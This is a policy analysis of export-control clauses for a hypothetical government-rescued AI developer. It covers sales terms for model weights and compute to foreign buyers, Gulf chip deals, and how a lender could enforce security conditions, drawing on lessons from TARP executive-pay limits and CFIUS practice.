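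The arrangement works mainly because Microsoft operates the machines and G42 wants more chips. Commerce can halt exports before each new shipment. But once a customer has a copy of the weights, the seller can withhold little except the next version. The penalties are harder to judge because Microsoft owns part of G42 and would be fining a company it has invested in.

### Terms in the Gulf chip deals

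The deals grew much larger in 2025. During President Trump's visit in May, the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 would build it, and American companies would run the data centers and sell cloud services from them. The UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, to bring its national security rules closer to America's, and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

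In November 2025 Commerce went further and let two Gulf companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, buy chips for themselves. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The announcement did not detail those requirements, so outsiders cannot tell how often anyone inspects the sites or what would count as a breach.

| | Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Abu Dhabi campus, May 2025 | Chips for G42 and HUMAIN, November 2025 |
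|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | Microsoft | American companies, for the most part | The Gulf companies |
| Main protection | Customer checks, licence conditions, arbitration | American operators and Emirati promises | Security and reporting conditions |
| What the US can withhold | Further chip licences | Further chip licences | Further chip licences |

The November 2026 rule also requires Gulf data centers that want new American chips to consider how much compute they supply to Chinese-owned customers, and requires their suppliers to investigate those customers' direct and indirect owners. But the deals in the table mostly concern chips, which a buyer has to install, power and eventually replace, so the deals are a good model for the compute terms in a rescue agreement and a weaker one for the terms on weights.

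### Five kinds of clause

Larkfield's sales terms would first have to define a foreign buyer. The definition should cover any foreign government, any company with a headquarters or ultimate parent abroad, and anyone acting for them. It should exclude Larkfield's own employees, whom the access rules already cover. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs as high as 70 percent, so a definition that included foreign-born employees could stop most of the engineers from working.

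The agreement could then use any of these clauses:

1. **Ban.** Larkfield gives no foreign buyer a copy of a covered model's weights, or the means to decrypt one, for payment or free of charge.
2. **Approved countries.** Larkfield hosts weights and rents out compute only to buyers whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in a listed country. The agencies may remove a country with 30 days' notice.
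3. **Notice and non-objection.** Larkfield sends the agencies the full contract before signing. For weights, it may proceed only with written consent. For compute, it may proceed after 15 business days without an objection.
4. **Checks on owners.** Larkfield identifies everyone who owns 10 percent or more of the buyer or can direct its decisions, and repeats the check every quarter. Related buyers count as one.
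5. **Resellers.** A reseller names every end user, accepts the same terms, allows audits and cuts off a user within 24 hours of a request. It may not sell to another reseller.

| Clause | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The newest and most dangerous weights | Blocks safe sales along with dangerous ones |
| Approved countries | A quick first filter for compute | A hostile buyer can open an office in a listed country |
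| Notice and non-objection | Large or unusual contracts | Takes expert staff, and delay can kill a deal |
| Checks on owners | Unfamiliar private companies | Nominees and shell companies can hide the real owner |
| Resellers | Compute that passes through several hands | Depends on records the reseller keeps |

The third clause treats silence from the agencies differently for compute and weights because a bad compute contract is easier to undo. If the agencies miss one, Larkfield can disconnect the customer the next day, but there may be no useful remedy if they miss a bad weights contract.

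The threshold is low, at 10 percent, because owners can divide their shares. Five partners with 20 percent each would all fall below a 25 percent threshold while together owning the whole company. The clause also has to cover control without ownership, such as a lender's power to replace the managers.

Larkfield's agreement would need to combine these clauses. It could ban sales of the weights of Larkfield's best model without written consent. The country list and owner checks would apply to all compute contracts above a modest size, and the reseller terms would apply whenever Larkfield sold through an intermediary. Ordinary interface customers could sign up without notice to the agencies until they reached a set volume, so officials would not have to review products such as translation apps.

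### A Gulf cloud company that wants hosted weights

Suppose an Abu Dhabi cloud company, owned mainly by a sovereign wealth fund, offers $300 million a year to host Larkfield's newest model locally and sell access to banks and ministries across the region.

A plain ban would rule out the sale. A country list would also settle the question quickly, but the result would depend on relations with the UAE rather than on who can enter the building. An ownership check would identify the sovereign fund, which is already publicly known. The customer list would be more useful because it could include a Chinese-owned subsidiary.

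Requiring notice and written consent would let the agencies propose safer terms for a sale. For example, Larkfield could host an older model in a locked area of the site, on machines that it or an American cloud company operates. The decryption keys would stay in the United States and expire every day. The buyer would name its customers each month and deposit money in advance as security against a breach. Disputes would go to arbitration outside the UAE.

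The buyer might reject this offer. Sending a question from Abu Dhabi to an American data center adds only about a fifth of a second, so distance is a small part of why the buyer wants local weights. It may want to comply with local data laws, or to have a model that the U.S. government cannot switch off. Wanting a model that cannot be switched off is understandable after the June order, but a lender worried about losing the weights would have to refuse. Larkfield could still sell the buyer access to its American servers.

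### A Singapore reseller that wants compute

A reseller in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 idle H100 chips in Larkfield's Texas data center for a year. At $2 per chip per hour, the contract would bring in about $35 million. The reseller plans to divide the capacity among clients it prefers not to name.

Export law would probably not stop the deal because the chips stay in Texas, even though they amount to about 32 million units of processing performance, well above the federal threshold. The November rule makes it harder to ship chips to Singapore, which may even make rented American capacity more attractive to such a reseller.

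A country list would not help much. Singapore is a close partner of the United States, and the reseller really is headquartered there. But so is the chip company Megaspeed. Tang reports that a Chinese executive once led Megaspeed, that it supplies computing power to Chinese companies from Southeast Asian data centers, and that investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. That suspicion may be wrong, and many Singapore resellers have ordinary clients, so Larkfield would have to find out who this reseller's clients are.

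The reseller and owner clauses suit this case best. The reseller would name its clients before they got access. Suppose one client, a Malaysian company founded two months earlier, wants 700 chips, just under the federal threshold. Larkfield would ask who finances the company and whether it shares owners with another client. Larkfield would also monitor chip use, since a training job keeps hundreds of chips busy together for weeks, while answering customers' questions usually produces a more varied load.

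If the reseller refused to name its clients, Larkfield should turn down the $35 million. If it agreed, the contract would be reasonable to allow, because no weights would leave the company and Larkfield could end the service at any time. The agencies would want an early review, perhaps after the first two weeks, since ending the service would not help once a customer had finished training a dangerous model.

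### An allied government that wants its own copy

Suppose a treaty ally asks to buy the weights for its hospitals and intelligence service. It wants a copy in its own country so that another order from Washington could not shut down public services overnight.

This is the best case for an exception to the ban. The ally already protects American secrets, and it has recent reason to fear a shutdown. An approved-country list would allow the sale without any check on how the ally would guard the weights. Checking the buyer's owners adds nothing when the buyer is a state.

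Larkfield cannot manage this risk by contract alone. Foreign states are difficult to sue because they have legal immunities, and a company that needs the ally's business would hesitate to accuse it of a breach. The two governments would need their own agreement. Arms sales provide a precedent, since countries that buy American weapons promise not to pass them on without US consent and accept checks on how they use them. A 2024 scheme for approving foreign data centers similarly required the host country to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

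The agreement could cover a single version of the model in a named facility and require security equal to Larkfield's own and a report of any suspected theft within an hour. The ally might allow American inspectors into a hospital data center but not into its intelligence service. If so, it could receive a copy of the model for the hospitals and use the model through an interface for everything else.

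The US government could also promise the ally, as Larkfield cannot, that it won't interrupt access without, say, a year's notice except in a defined emergency. That might satisfy the ally without any transfer of weights. It would be worth trying first, because if the weights were transferred, the ally would still have a copy even if a later government there became hostile.

### Copying, free release and foreign rivals

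Customers can copy a model's abilities through its interface, and the accounts that Anthropic linked to three Chinese companies show that this happens on a large scale. Guarding the weights is still worthwhile, because copying takes a great many queries, which gives the seller a chance to notice, and the resulting model usually lacks some of the original's abilities. To slow copying, though not end it, the sales terms should forbid customers to train competing models on the answers and require proof of identity above a set volume of queries. The reseller clause also helps, because a reseller can hide hundreds of accounts behind one.

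A company could also give its weights away. Export controls generally do not apply to published software and technology, so Larkfield might need a licence to sell its model to one blacklisted buyer but not to post it online. A failing developer could publish its weights to win users and then charge them for support. The draft ban therefore includes free transfers, although a limit on publication is more open to a free-speech challenge than a limit on private sales.

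Graylin and Rosenwasser object more broadly that buyers go elsewhere when the United States restricts its models. The day after the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download. The UAE's K2-Think and Singapore's national model both build on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

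The OpenRouter figure overstates the shift, because many large customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and never appear in its data. The GLM release could hardly have been built in a day, so the order probably affected how it was marketed more than whether it was built. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that chip controls pushed China to catch up, while Introl points to data suggesting that the controls widened America's lead in compute. Both could be right, since a country can fall behind in chips and still produce good models.

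The objection is strongest for models that rivals can already match. If a Gulf buyer can download an equally good model from China, refusing to sell Larkfield's costs money and protects little. The ban should cover only models that are clearly better or more dangerous than those anyone can download. The January 2025 rule had a similar exemption. The agencies should review the list every six months, because a model that is too dangerous to sell now might be fit for release within a year.

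### The cost to a company that must recover

Sales limits would also reduce the income that Larkfield needs to repay its loan. If the Gulf buyer took interface access worth $180 million a year instead of the $300 million licence, Larkfield would lose $120 million a year. That is 6 percent of its $2 billion loan, so a lender charging 6 percent interest would have to waive all the interest to make up the difference.

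The government should estimate this cost before it signs and account for it in the terms of the rescue, through a lower interest rate or a longer repayment period. Otherwise the company's initial budget would include revenue from foreign contracts it was not allowed to accept. The lender can limit the loss by leaving interface sales largely open and answering requests about compute quickly. A government agency could also buy some of the idle capacity for research.

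The government should not loosen the terms so far that Larkfield can sell its best weights abroad. If the company's recovery plan depends on that sale, the government would be lending $2 billion to keep it alive and still losing control of the technology. It would do better to refuse the plan and either look for an American buyer or let the company go through bankruptcy with the weights under guard.

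## Would the government enforce an agreement against a company it had rescued?

The government can most easily refuse a bad recovery plan before it has lent anything. Once Larkfield has spent the loan, punishing it for a breach could cost the Treasury part of what it lent. The government would have a financial reason to overlook the breach, and its record after 2008 suggests that it might.

### Who would pay a fine

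A CFIUS fine normally falls on private companies or investors that wanted a deal and have money of their own, but Larkfield would depend on public money. If the Treasury paid it a $500 million instalment and then fined it $60 million, the company would have $440 million left, still owe $500 million, and have less to spend on security. If the government also owned 40 percent of the shares, it would bear roughly $24 million of the fine as a shareholder.

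The same fine might be too small to matter to a larger company, but revenue alone is a poor guide to how much a fine would hurt. T-Mobile's $60 million fine is the largest that CFIUS has published. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $60 million fine would equal only about 0.35 percent of that revenue, but it would have increased Anthropic's $567 million operating loss for the quarter by more than a tenth.

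A fine after a theft would also come too late to protect the model, because nobody can recall the copies. It helps only if the threat of it makes the company spend more on security beforehand. Suppose better defenses would cost Larkfield $40 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to 2 percent. If each theft brought a $60 million fine, the defenses would save an average of only $4.8 million a year in fines. Leaving aside the company's other losses from a theft, the fine would have to reach $500 million to justify the spending. A company close to insolvency could not pay that, and its managers would know it. Penalties for failed audits and missed deadlines would work better because they apply before the weights are stolen.

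Even those could be expensive for the lender. Suppose Larkfield has received three of its four instalments, totalling $1.5 billion, and then fails the audit for the fourth.

- If the Treasury withholds the last $500 million, Larkfield collapses and the Treasury recovers 30 percent of its loan, or $450 million.
- If the Treasury pays, Larkfield has a 70 percent chance of surviving and repaying the full $2 billion. Otherwise the Treasury recovers 30 percent. The average recovery is $1.58 billion, or $1.08 billion after subtracting the extra payment.

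On these invented figures, ignoring the failed audit leaves the Treasury $630 million better off on average. To justify enforcing the agreement, an official would have to believe that the security risk outweighed that sum, and the risk does not appear in the Treasury's accounts.

### Executive pay after 2008

Limits on executive pay at rescued companies are a well-documented test of this problem. In 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a rescue fund for banks and other companies, and limited pay at the companies that took its money. In February 2009 President Obama promised that top executives at companies receiving extraordinary help would get no more than $500,000, plus stock they could not cash in until taxpayers were repaid. The Treasury set up an office under a "special master" to approve pay for the 25 highest-paid employees at each of seven companies.

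A separate watchdog, the Special Inspector General for TARP (SIGTARP), examined the results in *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013), which covers the insurer AIG, General Motors (GM) and Ally, GM's former lending arm. In 2012 the special master's office approved all 18 raises the companies requested, worth $6.2 million. One went to an employee of an Ally subsidiary weeks before the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. Of the 69 executives, 54 percent received packages of $3 million or more. About 63 percent received more than the median for similar jobs elsewhere, although under the office's own guideline pay should generally not exceed that median.

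Newsday reported that AIG had repaid its $182 billion by January 2013, but GM still owed $21.5 billion and Ally $11.4 billion. The office still kept loosening executive pay limits at GM and Ally. SIGTARP's *Treasury Significantly Loosened Executive Pay Limits Resulting in Excessive Pay* (2014) found that approved pay for their top employees was 28 percent higher in 2013 than in 2009. The number with cash salaries above $500,000 had risen from 5 to 16. By the time of that report, taxpayers had lost $11.2 billion on GM and $1.8 billion on Ally.

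SIGTARP traced the problem to the office's main goal of getting the money back. The companies warned that underpaid executives would leave, putting repayment at risk. Kenneth Feinberg, the first special master, said the executives did not leave. An AI company could make the same threat about its researchers, and it would be more believable because rivals compete hard for them.

Patricia Geoghegan, Feinberg's successor, defended the office's record before a House subcommittee in February 2013. *Testimony of Acting Special Master for TARP Executive Compensation Patricia Geoghegan* states that the office had cut average cash pay at the seven companies by more than 90 percent and average total pay by more than half. Most of the remaining pay was stock. The rules also required her to keep the companies competitive enough to repay their assistance, and as a group they had repaid all $352 billion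 and over $6 billion more. BenefitsPRO (2013) reported that, in a letter to the watchdog, she said it was unfair to call the pay excessive and described the median as "a benchmark".

Both accounts are largely right, because they start from different years. The office cut pay deeply at first and then allowed more and more exceptions. Geoghegan pointed out that 23 people had cash salaries above $500,000 in 2012, compared with 22 in 2010. But her office reviewed 119 packages in 2010 and 70 in 2012, so the share above that level rose from 18 percent to 33 percent. The trend also varied by company. In 2013, total pay fell by about 10 percent for the 16 Ally executives who stayed in the top group and rose by 6 percent for their 14 counterparts at GM.

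The companies asked for exceptions to the limits instead of breaking them, and the Treasury granted the exceptions, so this history is better evidence about waivers than about fines. Larkfield could likewise ask for three more months to install its limit on outbound data, then for an exemption for one foreign contract, with a plausible reason each time. Officials might be firmer about security than about salaries, but they would face the same argument that strictness endangers the loan.

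### Conditions that help the lender

The government was much tougher about conditions that protected its money. Its December 2008 loans required GM and Chrysler to produce credible recovery plans. In March 2009 the Obama administration rejected both plans, made GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign, and offered GM enough money to operate for 60 days and Chrysler enough for 30. Both companies had filed for bankruptcy by June 1.

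A lender would probably enforce some of Larkfield's terms more willingly than others. Vetting and access limits protect the lender's collateral, but limits on foreign sales reduce the income that would repay the loan. Officials would be most tempted to waive the sales limits, so those terms most need an enforcer other than the lender.

Strict conditions can also encourage a company to repay early. Bank of America and Citigroup told SIGTARP that the pay limits made them want to leave the exceptional-assistance programs as soon as they could in 2009. Early repayment was good for taxpayers, but an AI company that repaid early to escape its security terms would still hold the model weights. The special master lost authority over AIG's pay after the company repaid, and AIG's chief executive told SIGTARP that the special master's practices would have no lasting impact. A security agreement should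 therefore run for a fixed number of years, whether or not the company has repaid.

### Five alternatives to a fine

| Sanction | Who bears most of the cost | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Money released in stages | The company, and the lender if the company collapses | Officials drop the conditions |
| Automatic consequences | Depends on the consequence | Nobody will certify the breach |
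| Removal of managers | The managers | Key staff leave with them |
| Personal liability | The managers | They hide problems or refuse the job |
| Government custody of the weights | The company | The government loses or misuses them |

Staged payments let the Treasury enforce an agreement without going to court, but officials can abandon the stages. Intel's 2024 grant agreement tied payments to project milestones. In August 2025 the government agreed to put $8.9 billion into Intel shares. According to Intel, $5.7 billion of that came from grants the government had awarded but not yet paid, and the rest came from Secure Enclave, a program to supply secure chips to the military. The Commerce Department then removed the milestones and certain other conditions on payment, as Intel (2025) told investors. The government received shares in return. It also kept Intel's duties under Secure Enclave,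 according to an earlier filing by Intel (2025). It is mildly encouraging for model weights that these defense obligations survived the removal of the commercial ones.

The Treasury could also withhold only $50 million of Larkfield's last $500 million. The company could survive without that amount, and the Treasury could pay contractors directly for the overdue security work. CFIUS did something similar when it offered to waive part of its $18 million fine if the parties completed their repairs.

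Automatic consequences leave less room for bargaining. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to restrict a bank as its capital falls below set levels, and eventually to close it. Hundreds of banks still failed after 2008, at great cost to the deposit insurance fund, partly because reported capital fell too late to give much warning. Larkfield's agreement could stop executive bonuses 30 days after a missed deadline, block new foreign contracts after 60 days and give the agencies another board seat after 90. None of these steps would take cash that the company needs to operate.

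But someone has to declare that Larkfield missed the deadline, and an auditor who knows the consequences may prefer to call the work "substantially complete". Officials can also rewrite the trigger, as they did with Intel's milestones. The agreement could delay any waiver until 30 days after the agencies had told Congress and published their reasons. CFIUS already has a weaker form of advance planning. According to GAO, the law requires it to have a plan for each agreement, including how it will respond if a company fails to cooperate with monitoring. Homeland Security officials told GAO that they wrote no separate plans because the agreements and existing guidance were enough.

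Removing managers punishes the people responsible and leaves the company its cash. Wagoner's resignation shows that the government can insist on a manager's removal while a company needs money. An AI developer may depend more on its leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Feinberg's experience suggests that such threats can be bluffs, but Microsoft had offered OpenAI's staff jobs, which made their threat more credible. The agencies could more easily use a narrower power to make Larkfield replace the executive in charge of a failed safeguard, with an approved substitute ready. Larkfield would first have to cut off the departing executive's access to the weights.

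Managers could also face personal losses. The special master's office once paid part of executives' compensation in stock that they could not sell until their company had repaid TARP. In 2012 it stopped using this stock for the chief executives of AIG, GM and Ally. Geoghegan told SIGTARP that it was "a burden" to pay them in stock "that has no value". Shares in a failing company are indeed a weak incentive. Larkfield could instead put a third of each senior executive's cash pay in escrow for three years. An executive who signed a false report or ignored an auditor's warning would forfeit it. The agreement should forbid the company and its insurers from making up the loss.

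Holding executives liable for every theft would be unfair, because a leading intelligence service might defeat good defenses. It would also give executives a reason to conceal thefts, and might deter the experienced security officers a failing company needs. Limiting liability to concealment and deliberate neglect avoids most of these problems, although neglect can be hard to prove.

The most drastic sanction would be to take custody of the weights. The government could move them to its own data center and let Larkfield run its service from there. A less drastic version would leave the machines where they are but have a federal agency issue the keys needed to load the model. The agency would stop issuing them after a serious breach. Either arrangement could prevent managers from secretly selling the weights, unless they had kept another copy.

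The government might not keep Larkfield's keys any safer. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An agency holding the keys would be another target for hackers, and a fault there could shut down the company's service. Officials might also hesitate to withhold the keys, because doing so would cut off the revenue that repays the loan. Custody is most practical for an unreleased model, because no customers depend on it. Even then, custody would give officials control over a powerful technology that they might want to use for themselves.

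### Secret terms

The public would pay for the rescue, but the terms would be secret if the agencies followed CFIUS practice. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use details of network designs and unrepaired flaws. But the Treasury has gone much further, having GAO omit from its public report even how many agreements each agency monitored and how many staff monitored them.

The pay limits were easier to study because the Treasury published its decisions online, and SIGTARP used those decisions to count the exceptions. The changes to Intel's grant became public because Intel has public shareholders and must report important contracts to them. A privately held AI company might not have to report such contracts publicly.

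A rescue agreement should therefore have a public summary, updated every quarter. It could give the size of the loan, the required security level, the number of inspections and missed deadlines, and every penalty or waiver with the reason for it. The congressional intelligence committees could receive a fuller version with the technical details. Attackers might still learn from a missed deadline where Larkfield was weak, so the agencies could delay that entry until the company had fixed the flaw, but for no more than six months. The agreement should also specify which figures the summary must include, so that officials could not leave out the embarrassing ones.

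### Officials who favor or punish a company

An official could waive terms for a company that pleased the president, or look for violations at one that did not. The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use makes the second danger easy to imagine. Lichtenberg reports that in June 2026 Trump spoke of making the AI companies "a partnership in this revolution". According to Stan, Trump threatened penalties for rogue AI agents in the October interview in which he considered taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Such penalties might be proper, but if the government owned shares in one developer and not in its rival, the rival would have reason to doubt that officials were treating both alike.

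Favoritism would be harder if every rescued company faced the same schedule of penalties and the government had to give written reasons for each penalty. The government could also limit its influence as a shareholder. Geoghegan explains that when AIG and GM held advisory votes on executive pay, the Treasury split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. It could do the same at an AI company on every question except security.

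Courts would offer some protection against unfair punishment. A judge could cancel a fine that had no basis in the agreement. The agencies would still need to freeze transfers of weights immediately, but they could be required to persuade a judge before extending the freeze beyond 72 hours. This protection is limited because judges often defer to officials on national security, as they did over TikTok.

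Courts are much less useful against favoritism. A company that escapes a penalty has no reason to sue, and since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that judges may not review an agency's decision not to enforce. Congress could make certain penalties mandatory and, within constitutional limits, specify who may sue if officials don't impose them.

### The lender as enforcer

The Treasury would probably be the lender, and it also chairs CFIUS. If the rescue agreement copied the CFIUS rule that all members must agree to a fine, the Treasury could block any fine that endangered its loan.

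A separate agency would not have that conflict, but it would need enforcement powers. SIGTARP was independent of the office that set executive pay, yet it could only recommend changes to that office's decisions. Its head, Romero (2013), told Congress that the Treasury had not implemented 50 of her agency's 114 recommendations. By September 2014, the Treasury had implemented only one of the agency's seven recommendations on executive pay.

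The Justice Department would be a reasonable choice for Larkfield because it already chairs Team Telecom and would have no loan to recover. It could have the power to freeze transfers, hold back an instalment and impose the scheduled penalties without the Treasury's consent. It would also need its own inspectors and budget, because CFIUS site visits fell sharply in 2025.

An enforcer with no money at stake might bankrupt the company over a minor breach. To reduce that risk, the Treasury could have ten days to propose another penalty that would fix the problem as well, while the Justice Department kept the final decision. Splitting the roles would help less if the president wanted to spare the company, because he can dismiss the heads of both departments. In that case, the 30-day public notice before a waiver would be more useful, since Congress and the company's rivals would learn of it in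 time to object.
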